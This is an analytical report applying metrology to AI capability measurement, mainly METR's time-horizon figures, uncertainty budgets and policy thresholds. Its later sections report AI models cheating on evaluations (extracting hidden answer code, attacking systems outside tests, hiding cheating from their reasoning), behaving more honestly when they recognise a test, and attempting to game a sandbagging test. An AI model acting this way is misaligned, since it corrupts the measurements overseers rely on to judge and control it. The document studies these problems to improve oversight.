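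The network has moved in this direction. After talks in San Diego in 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the network has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests.

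The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had its first best practice guidance ready for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) argues that businesses and governments will need high-quality measurement science and independent evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) in a related series by network members, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result. Traceability requires both good reporting and a reference that everyone can measure, and the network doesn't yet have such a reference.

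Such a system also needs institutes that keep publishing, because other countries can't check results they never see. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reports that an American AI-testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports.

National metrology institutes have the most experience running such comparisons, but their work on AI is at an early stage. BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* describes a workshop for their directors where a speaker from the French institute discussed certifying AI models and one from the German institute discussed reference data for AI.

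Britain's NPL has taken part in European projects on AI that analyses heart recordings, mammograms, data from wearable devices and pollen. In those fields, specialists can often establish the right answers for a set of recordings or images, which serve as a reference for testing the AI. None of these projects measures the general capability of a language model. NPL expects other organisations or regulators to handle ongoing checks that AI systems comply with rules.

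NPL may not favour a single capability unit. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* summarises a report that NPL published in March 2026 after a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. The report recommends judging an AI system by its intended purpose and the consequences of failure, and measuring its real-world effects rather than the model alone. Under that approach, metrology institutes would start with separate references for particular uses, much as WHO has separate units for insulin and vitamin D.

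## How uncertain a capability figure is

METR's time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The true figure could be less than one working day or more than eight, and the interval leaves out some known sources of error. METR published estimates of several of these on 20 March 2026. With those estimates, one can list everything that might be wrong with the 12-hour figure and work out the total uncertainty, as a calibration laboratory does for a weight.

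### How metrologists combine errors

The international uncertainty guide sets out the method. Suppose a grocer's scale is known to read 0.02 pounds high, and it shows 5.31 pounds for a bag of apples. An inspector first subtracts the known error, which leaves 5.29 pounds. The inspector then lists the errors of unknown size and gives each one a standard uncertainty, which is the typical size of that error, expressed as a standard deviation.

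Repeated weighings of the same bag might have a standard deviation of 0.004 pounds. The display shows only hundredths of a pound, so the exact reading could be anywhere within 0.005 pounds of the displayed one. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.005/√3, or about 0.003 pounds. The inspector's test weights might contribute an uncertainty of 0.001 pounds.

Independent errors partly cancel, since some will be too high and others too low. Their combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

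u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

For the apples, this is √(0.004² + 0.003² + 0.001²), or about 0.005 pounds. On a bell curve, 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so the inspector reports 5.29 pounds, give or take 0.01. The list of sources and their sizes, called an uncertainty budget, also shows which improvements are worth making. Perfect test weights, for example, would still leave the total at 0.005 pounds, because squaring makes the largest term dominate.

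The inspector has to correct the known error first because squaring an error removes its sign. Otherwise, the inspector would be treating a scale that always reads high as equally likely to read low in the budget. The formula also fails when errors have a common cause. If the inspector calibrates two scales with the same faulty weight, weighing half the apples on each won't make the errors cancel.

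Errors in time horizons tend to be multiplicative, so a horizon of any length is more likely to be wrong by a factor of two than by two hours. The budget for Opus 4.6 therefore uses natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor of two up or down becomes plus or minus 0.69, and a 30 percent reduction becomes −0.36.

### What an incomplete definition adds

Some uncertainty remains no matter how carefully you measure. Most people are about a centimetre taller in the morning than in the evening, because their spines compress during the day. A doctor with a perfect ruler still can't give someone's height to the nearest millimetre unless the definition of height includes a time of day. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, and only a more detailed definition can reduce it.

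In Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition of the time horizon, a system's success rate at each task length is an average over tasks drawn at random from some large population. The time horizon therefore depends on that population as well as on the system.

METR has not fully described that population. In METR's January note, a main contributor to the original study accepts that different reasonable ways of extending the suite to longer tasks could give quite different trends. None of the tasks involves working back and forth with a person, so if a system had a three-year horizon, we could not tell whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

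The human times also depend on conventions, such as how skilled the workers should be, how to treat failed attempts and which average to use. The January note estimates that other conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, or 0.22 in natural logarithms. The budget below leaves out this variation because a regulator could remove it by specifying the conventions in the rule.

The definition also determines which errors count toward the uncertainty. NIST's 2026 guidance on statistics for AI evaluation distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A law about software capability concerns the wider population of tasks, and METR's 228 tasks are a small sample of it, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. It would add none if the law were only about those 228 tasks.

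### The luck of the tasks

METR uses the bootstrap to estimate how much a different sample might change the result. It draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks from each chosen family, and model runs from each chosen task, in the same way, then fits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the recorded horizons form the interval, which for most models extends about a factor of two in each direction.

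For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from the estimate divided by 2.3 to the estimate multiplied by 5.5. It is this wide because the suite has few long tasks. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. If a random draw happens to contain mostly tasks that the model solved, the fitted curve may still be above 50 percent at 30 hours, where the suite ends. The horizon is then extrapolated to task lengths that METR never tested.

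A shortage of tasks also affected estimates for earlier models. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's data included only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of 2025.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. Opus 4.6's horizon drops to about seven hours without the public tasks. This drop is one example of that uncertainty, so it should not be counted again in the uncertainty budget.

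Comparisons between models are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. On the old suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which overlaps widely with the one for Opus 4.6. But when two models are tested on the same tasks, their estimates share much of the error, as when a suite that happens to be too easy raises both horizons.

Suppose two horizons each have a standard uncertainty of 0.5, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The uncertainty of their difference is √(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.32, compared with 0.71 if the errors were independent. Even so, according to the January note, there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent better than the previous best.

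### The choice of curve

The bootstrap repeats METR's calculation on different samples, so it can't reveal a mistake in the calculation, such as the one METR corrected in March 2026. In that case, an extra term made the curves too shallow. The term was a penalty proportional to the square of the slope β, a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme.

The penalty made the 50 percent horizons too short for weak models and too long for strong ones, while the 80 percent horizons were generally too short. The 12-hour figure already includes the correction, so the uncertainty budget doesn't need to account for this mistake.

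A correctly fitted logistic curve can still be the wrong shape. It predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises each result by −ln p, where p is the curve's predicted probability of that result. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9 percent adds a penalty of −ln 0.001, or 6.9, while a failure at a predicted rate of 50 percent adds only 0.69. A few surprising failures on one-minute tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve usually crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, and there are no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it.

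METR demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, so that any system might fail an easy task. Another used a curve from survival analysis, which treats failure at a task like a death in a medical study. Several drew a line through the data without assuming a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

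METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and used each method to predict the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

The horizons these alternatives give generally stay inside METR's published intervals, partly because the intervals are wide. But Nguyen and Fithian's curves moved the horizons of some GPT-4-era models outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. A bootstrap interval doesn't bound errors caused by the choice of curve.

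### How noisy the human times are

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact. To find out how wrong these times might be, METR measured how far individual times were from the geometric mean on tasks that several people had completed. It also compared estimates with measured times on tasks where someone had estimated the time before other people completed them.

The standard deviation, in natural logarithms, was 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. About 80 percent of attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts divides the noise by the square root of their number, so three attempts reduce the standard deviation from 0.78 to 0.45. The table shows the resulting uncertainty for a task that METR lists at 10 hours.

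| Basis for the 10 hours | Standard deviation in logarithms | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's estimate | 1.05 | 1.3 to 78 hours |
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 2.2 to 46 hours |
| Three timed attempts | 0.45 | 4.1 to 24 hours |
| Ten timed attempts | 0.25 | 6.2 to 16 hours |

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example of such noise. METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If the hard version really took 50 percent longer than the easy one, two independent expert estimates with this much noise would put them in the wrong order about 39 percent of the time.

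Noise also makes the longest tasks in a suite look longer than they are. Some tasks are at the top of the list because they really are long, and others because someone overestimated them. Suppose that tasks typically take two hours, that their true lengths have a standard deviation of 1.5 in logarithms, and that an expert estimates one at 20 hours. The best guess keeps only part of the logarithmic distance between 2 and 20:

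1.5² / (1.5² + 1.05²) = 0.67

The expected length is then 2 × 10^0.67, or about nine hours. A model that solves this task gets credit for 20 hours of work.

METR estimated the effect on its horizons in two ways, first by treating every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight. Recent models' 50 percent horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent, but some remained above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

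The second method, SIMEX, adds noise to the data because METR can't remove the noise already there. For each amount of added noise, METR created 200 altered versions of the data and recalculated the horizons. Opus 4.6's average horizon rose as the noise increased. METR extended this trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise, and got 7 hours 38 minutes, 36 percent lower than the published figure.

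METR thinks noise might account for about 30 percent of the leading models' horizons, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. When it doubled the noise it believed was already present, the effect in individual datasets ranged from no change to a 150 percent increase. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50 percent horizon.

### A budget for the 12 hours

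The budget must also include the random error in human times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, calculated the horizons with the uncertainty of each human time included, which made the confidence intervals 14 percent wider. The budget applies the same percentage to Opus 4.6.

| Source | Effect on the horizon | In natural logarithms | Treatment in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
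| Choice of tasks and luck between runs | 5.3 to 66 hours | −0.82 to +1.70 | Random: standard uncertainty 0.42 down, 0.87 up |
| Random errors in human times | Interval 14% wider | — | Random: 0.23 down, 0.48 up |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Down to −0.43 | Bias: joint correction |
| Overestimated long tasks | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0 to 60% possible | −0.36, with 0 to −0.92 possible | Bias: joint correction, with an uncertainty of 0.26 |

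Dividing each side of METR's interval by 1.96 gives the first pair of standard uncertainties. The second pair are the amounts that make the total 14 percent larger when combined with the first pair by root sum of squares. The 0.26 comes from treating every value between 0 and −0.92 as equally likely, as with the rounding error on the grocer's scale.

The two biases overlap considerably, so they need to be corrected together. Using a shared slope lowers the horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4, and adjusting the original curve for noise lowers it by 36 percent. Applying both reductions in turn would give 5.4 hours. But when METR adjusted the shared-slope curve for noise, the horizon fell by only another 6 percent, to 7.85 hours.

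METR made the noise adjustment with four different curves and got horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The middle of these results is about 7.3 hours, so the joint correction is −0.50. The remaining uncertainties can then go into the root sum of squares:

downwards: √(0.42² + 0.23² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.54

upwards: √(0.87² + 0.48² + 0.26²) ≈ 1.03

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 2.9 downwards and 7.5 upwards. The corrected horizon is about 7 hours, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.5 to 55 hours.

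This interval is approximate, because calculating the two sides separately is a shortcut and some overlap remains. The highest results in METR's bootstrap probably come from samples with very shallow curves, a problem that the joint correction already addresses, so 55 hours may be too high. The same poorly measured long tasks affect both the second and fourth lines of the table. METR warns against relying much on its noise-adjusted figures and has not replaced the published 12 hours with them.

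In the uncertainty budget, the choice of tasks accounts for about 60 percent of the squared uncertainty on the lower side and 70 percent on the upper side, so adding long tasks would reduce the uncertainty more than timing more people on the existing ones. Both are expensive, and people would also have to be timed on each new long task.

### Results above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, along with the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The warning applies to the suite of 228 tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues have since used harder tasks. Much of Opus 4.6's interval was already above 16 hours.

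In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find out quickly what it could not do. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reports that the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's capability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

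METR still judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it based this judgment partly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, and it said a more confident assessment would need more time and tests.

### Why the trend is firmer than its points

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling times.

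A systematic error has such a large effect because it doesn't average out. Suppose 50 tasks determine a model's horizon and each human time has an independent error of 0.78 in its natural logarithm. The error in their average is typically 0.78/√50, or 0.11, which changes the horizon by about 12 percent. If all 50 times are wrong by 0.78 in the same direction, perhaps because METR hired unusually slow people, the horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.2.

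If the same error affects every model, the doubling time stays the same, as the equation for a steady trend on METR's chart shows:

log₂ h = a + m/d

Here h is the horizon of the best model, m is the number of months since the start and d is the doubling time. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds 1.2 to a and leaves d unchanged.

Even an error that affects only the newest model makes little difference to a doubling time measured over a long period. GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 and Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 2026 are about 14.4 doublings apart, or one every 5.8 months over the seven years. If the 12 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true doubling time is between 5.4 and 6.4 months.

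The same error matters much more over a short period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, so reaching 12 hours a year later took 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If the 12-hour figure is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the doubling time could be from 2.5 to 5 months. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of the long-run trend than of how much it has recently accelerated.

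An error that grows with task length can distort the trend. Suppose METR's times are correct for its shortest tasks but half as long as they should be for tasks 10,000 times longer. A ten-thousandfold increase is 13.3 doublings, but METR would count only 12.3, so its doubling time would be about 8 percent too long. METR argues in its January note that such errors would hardly affect the long-run doubling time because the tasks span such a wide range of lengths.

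That argument is weaker for the past two years, when the best models have progressed mostly on long tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if METR consistently overestimated or underestimated how long its many untimed long tasks take, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. The effect would be similar if stronger programmers took on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

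The trend also depends on the definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. On METR's data, this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The two results are compatible because they measure different quantities. The faster trend relies on METR's data about how often people failed, which METR gives little weight.

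Knowing the past trend well also doesn't settle how it will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of growth, including steady doubling and accelerating growth, to the results from METR's January 2026 suite, and all four fit about equally well. With steady doubling, the horizon would reach 125 years of human work, a milestone in some forecasts, between June 2031 and October 2033. With one of the accelerating curves, it would do so between July 2028 and March 2032. A METR researcher replied that some of the curves would probably fit worse with the results from 2019 onwards. The analysis was then rerun with all of METR's older data, and the curves still differed little in fit.

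### The dispute over 80 percent horizons

The same analysis claims that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" can mean either that the system has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it succeeds at 80 percent of randomly chosen one-hour tasks.

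Suppose a system succeeds 97 percent of the time on the easiest third of one-hour tasks, 80 percent on the middle third and 30 percent on the hardest third. Its success rate is 80 percent on a typical task but averages 69 percent over all the tasks. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. The system's 80 percent horizon is therefore one hour if it is defined by the typical task, but shorter if it is defined by the average. The two definitions give the same 50 percent horizon, because at that level the effects of easy and hard tasks balance.

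METR originally reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The critic's model gives 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure is 42 minutes, and the critic's are about 110 and 5 minutes. People who delegate work usually care about randomly chosen tasks, so if the critic's model is right, METR's figures are far too optimistic for them.

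METR's researchers agreed that randomly chosen tasks are the right basis but said their method already comes close to using them. METR fits its curve to every run at each task length, so the average includes the results from hard tasks. The critic conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as measuring typical tasks but still defended the lower estimates.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and used it to calculate horizons for randomly chosen tasks. For recent leading AI models, the 80 percent horizons were about twice as long as METR's, instead of ten times shorter. The statistician suggested that the two statistical models differ in how they treat tasks whose human times are only estimates. If an expert estimates that a ten-hour task takes one hour, a statistical model that uses that estimate will treat it as an extraordinarily hard one-hour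 task. The critic's model included tasks with estimated times when calculating how much difficulty varies, while the statistician's handled them separately.

This explanation is plausible because the estimates are noisy, but neither side has tested it by running both models on the same tasks. METR's March note also suggests that the published 80 percent horizons are too short, by perhaps 20 percent because of noise in the human times and by up to half because of the choice of curve. The critic's factor of ten therefore looks unlikely, but an 80 percent horizon is still too uncertain to use without stating which tasks it covers and how the tester treated estimated times.

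## Whether the number survives becoming a target

The uncertainty budget for Claude Opus 4.6 covers unintended errors but leaves out the possibility that someone wants the reading to be high or low. Weighing a bag of apples doesn't change its weight, but AI developers can train a model on tasks like those in a test, and the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments rely on them for control.

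A developer wants a high score to attract customers, but if a law attaches duties to high scores, it also has a reason to want a low one. Car makers have twice been in that position.

### The horsepower tax and the Volkswagen tests

Britain's horsepower formula left out the stroke, the distance an engine's pistons travel. From 1921 owners paid £1 a year in tax for each rated horsepower, so makers built engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes. The Morris Eight of the 1930s had cylinders 57 millimetres wide and a stroke of 90 millimetres, which gave it a capacity of 918 cubic centimetres and a rating of only 8 horsepower. A long stroke limits how fast an engine can safely turn, so drivers paid less tax but got worse engines.

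For cars registered from 1947, the government taxed total capacity instead, and a year later it switched to a flat £10. Makers gradually moved to wider cylinders. Ford's 1959 Anglia had cylinders 81 millimetres wide with a stroke of 48. Its capacity was only 9 percent larger than the Morris's, but the old formula would have rated it at 16 horsepower. The reform ended the distortion because the government stopped trying to tax power. A regulator who needs to know which AI systems are most capable can't stop measuring capability.

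Unlike the makers of long-stroke engines, Volkswagen broke the rule. Laboratory emissions tests followed a published pattern of speeds. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. About 11 million cars had the software.

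The European Union added a road test for new models in 2017, which at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Since 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on sale, and the European Commission can fine makers up to €30,000 per car. Roadside sensors have since measured much less nitrogen oxide from diesel cars approved under the road test than from those approved just before it. But the road test covers only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and some cars emit more outside those conditions.

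### Tasks that developers can see

About 15 percent of the tasks in METR's suite are public: one of the 66 single-step tasks, 28 of the 157 longer software tasks and all five RE-Bench problems in machine-learning research. The public listings include a request that developers not train on these tasks. Excluding the public tasks shortens Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 40 percent.

METR has several reasons for thinking the scores on the public tasks are legitimate. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems, which account for almost all of the difference. The model also did very well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's assurance, and a simple check for memorised text could miss training on close copies. The results on similar tasks are better evidence, though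 they also come from Anthropic.

Some of the improvement remains without the public tasks. On the full set of tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is about 2.4 times Opus 4.5's, which was about 4.9 hours after METR's March correction. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by no more than 10 percent. If the same is true of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6's horizon on the private tasks is 1.3 to 1.6 times Opus 4.5's.

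Keeping the tasks private wouldn't stop a developer from training on similar work. The critic who counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's suite also pointed out that short descriptions of them were public. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning projects. A developer could pay for hundreds of exercises like these without seeing METR's own. The critic didn't accuse any company of doing this, and noted that companies have commercial reasons to train on such work anyway.

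By a rough calculation, solving seven more tasks would double a model's horizon, which corresponds to seven months of progress on METR's original trend. The range from one to four hours spans two doublings and contains about 14 tasks, or about seven per doubling. If the tasks are evenly spread on METR's logarithmic scale, each extra task a model solves adds about a seventh of a doubling, or 10 percent, to its horizon.

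What a developer leaves out of training can matter as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The critic suspected that Anthropic had limited the model's cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, the model's one-hour horizon partly reflected that choice.

### Cheating during the test

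Models can also raise their own scores by exploiting flaws in a test. In one case, this made the result almost useless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

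| Treatment of detected cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | — |

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

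UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers outside the exercise. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability alone.

When UK AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. The institute therefore reviews the transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but the checks slow its work and may become less effective as models improve.

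### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested could behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure.

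An alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be easier. The 96 percent is therefore little evidence of whether the model would get a different score on a capability test. A high rate of suspicion also doesn't show that a model can recognise a test. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of tests and 95 percent of real jobs, its suspicion would barely help distinguish the two.

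There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's behaviour-audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic got these figures using tools that examine a model's internal state, but it gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

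In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, then added a line telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. In a separate programming task, Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws that nobody had planted as a trap. This was a couple of days' work and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a model can look more honest in tests it can recognise than it is elsewhere.

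For capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. By December 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game a sandbagging test run by the testing organisation Apollo, according to the news site Forkast. In about 70 percent of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong about what the test was measuring. A model that misjudges a test's purpose can't reliably aim for a particular score. The attempt still matters, because later models may guess better.

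The lack of spontaneous sandbagging shouldn't reassure a regulator much. An AI developer controls its model's training and instructions, so if the model can underperform on request, a dishonest developer can make it do so, just as Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Kaplan raised a similar concern about pretraining loss. A margin for measurement error near a legal limit wouldn't prevent this, because deliberate underperformance could lower a model's score by more than the margin.

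### How inspectors protect a scale

Legal metrology deals with measurements required by law, including those that determine prices and taxes. Its inspectors have to assume that some traders will cheat. Before a manufacturer can sell a new design of shop scale, a laboratory tests an example at different loads and temperatures, a procedure called type approval. A seal over the adjustment screw then shows whether anyone has altered a scale since its last check. Many electronic scales instead have a counter that goes up with every adjustment. Inspectors arrive without notice and bring their own weights, because a dishonest shopkeeper could supply false ones.

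For AI, the counterpart of type approval is independent testing before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Compulsory testing would prevent developers from skipping this step, but it would delay releases. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a developer that updated its model every month would be waiting between a quarter and almost half of the time.

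The tester also needs the freedom to report what it finds. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on this kind of evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment of the company, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Full publication would make the assessment easier to check but might speed up the development that the regulator is trying to supervise.

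A digital fingerprint could serve as the seal. A standard calculation turns a model's file into a short string of characters, and changing even one parameter produces a different string. A regulator could compare fingerprints to check that the model on sale is the one the laboratory tested. The fingerprint would also have to cover the scaffold and the instructions, which affect results without changing the model. Every routine update would break the seal. Inspectors would also need access to developers' own computers, where most leading models run.

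Testers could carry out unannounced inspections by using ordinary customer accounts and giving the model tasks that look like normal work. This would make it harder for a developer to prepare a special version for the test. But customers get the model with its safety filters, which may block the dangerous abilities a regulator most wants to measure. OpenAI gave METR access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions and to its unedited reasoning. An inspector posing as a customer would have neither. A regulator would therefore have to test through both customer accounts and special access from the developer, and pay for two sets of tests.

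Private tasks that the tester keeps are the equivalent of the inspector's own weights. METR runs downloadable models only through providers that promise not to keep any data from its private tasks. Private tasks are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair, correctly marked or relevant. METR's openness allowed the critic to count its tasks, but it would also help a developer that wanted to target them.

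Exam boards deal with this conflict by writing new papers each year and publishing the old ones. A tester could do the same with AI tasks and let independent auditors inspect the current set in confidence. But timing people on every new task costs money. The tester would also have to reuse some tasks to keep results comparable over time, and each reuse gives developers another chance to learn what those tasks contain.

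### Telling a real gain from a higher score

Developers can fairly reply that a score ought to rise when a model improves. Someone who practises parking for a driving test really does learn to park. Much of what looks like training for METR's tasks is training to write software, which is what customers pay for. A rising score is therefore not evidence of gaming, and a tester has to look at how far the improvement carries over to other tasks:

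| Explanation of the higher score | Familiar public tasks | New private tasks of the same kind | Other kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Large gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Narrow training | Large gain | Large gain | Little or no gain |
| Broad improvement | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |

The new tasks should date from after the model's training. The tester should also run the previous model on them, because an easier set of tasks could otherwise look like progress. On this test, Opus 4.6's results are hard to explain by memorised answers alone, because its horizon also rose on private tasks. The results are consistent with a real improvement that was especially large on problems such as making code faster. Whether such a narrow gain should count depends on the measurand. If a law concerns software capability, a real improvement in one part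 of software work counts, but it shouldn't be treated as progress in the rest.

Other checks can detect a model that is holding back. With the developer's permission, a tester can train the model briefly on a few similar tasks. If a handful of examples raises its success rate from 20 to 80 percent, the model probably had most of the ability already. The tester can also run capability tasks with and without a line that identifies them as a test, as peralice did for behaviour. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would prove little if the model already treated both versions as likely tests.

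Comparing a model's test results with its success on similar jobs for paying customers would be the nearest equivalent of measuring a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. A model that solved far fewer four-hour tasks in tests than in customers' projects would deserve a closer look. But customers' projects are often confidential, and someone would have to judge whether the model had finished each one and how long a person would have needed.

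## When a capability figure can carry a policy threshold

Even an honest test by an independent laboratory gives a result with a range of uncertainty. If that range includes a legal limit, someone has to decide which side of the limit the system counts as being on. Factory inspectors and traffic police face this problem every day, and metrologists have a standard way of handling it.

### Wrong passes and wrong fails

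The international guide to such decisions is JCGM 106, reissued as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It distinguishes the tolerance limit on the true value, which nobody can observe, from the acceptance limit on the measured value, which the inspector acts on. A decision rule is a written statement of how the inspector will allow for measurement uncertainty, and it should exist before the measurement.

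An inspector can mistakenly pass an item that is over the limit or fail one that is within it. The guide calls the chance of a wrong pass the consumer's risk and the chance of a wrong fail the producer's risk, after the people who usually bear the consequences.

The simplest approach is to set the acceptance limit at the tolerance limit and ignore the measurement uncertainty. An item that measures almost exactly at the limit has about a 50 percent chance of being on the wrong side. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, says that this comparison on its own can't define a valid decision rule. Inspectors of measuring instruments use it, but they also cap the uncertainty. For example, if a scale may be wrong by up to 0.03 pounds, the uncertainty of the test must be no more than 0.01 pounds.

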